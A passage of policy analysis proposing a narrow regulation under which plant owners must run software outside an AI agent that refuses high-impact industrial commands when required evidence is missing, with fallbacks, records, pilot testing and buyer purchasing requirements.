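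These objections apply mostly to a detailed rule and are weaker against a narrow one. A narrow rule could cover only high-impact actions at plants where a mistake endangers people or an essential supply. It could require the owner to have software outside the agent that refuses a command when a named evidence item is missing, a tested fallback for each refusal, and a record of both. The owner would still set the age limits, choose the approvers and define operating envelopes. Emergency stops and protective systems would be exempt. An inspector could test compliance in an afternoon by withholding approval for a harmless command on a test controller and checking whether the output changes.

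Plants already covered by process-safety rules would be the natural place to start, because they have staff who review changes and investigate incidents. Plants with old equipment could meet the requirement by using gateways instead of new controllers. The rule would still cost money, and regulators should first try it at a few plants and count how many harmful commands it stops and how many useful ones it delays.

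Buyers can set their own requirements before a regulator does. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that they should demand evidence of bounded write access, protected recovery and safe operation after a failure, instead of relying on lists of features. A large utility that put a refusal test into its purchasing terms could change a vendor's product sooner than a new law would. According to the same article, NIST released a new draft of its OT security guide on 21 September and is taking public comments until 30 November. If the guide included a recommendation on missing evidence, following it would be voluntary, but purchasing departments and, later, regulators could adopt the same text.
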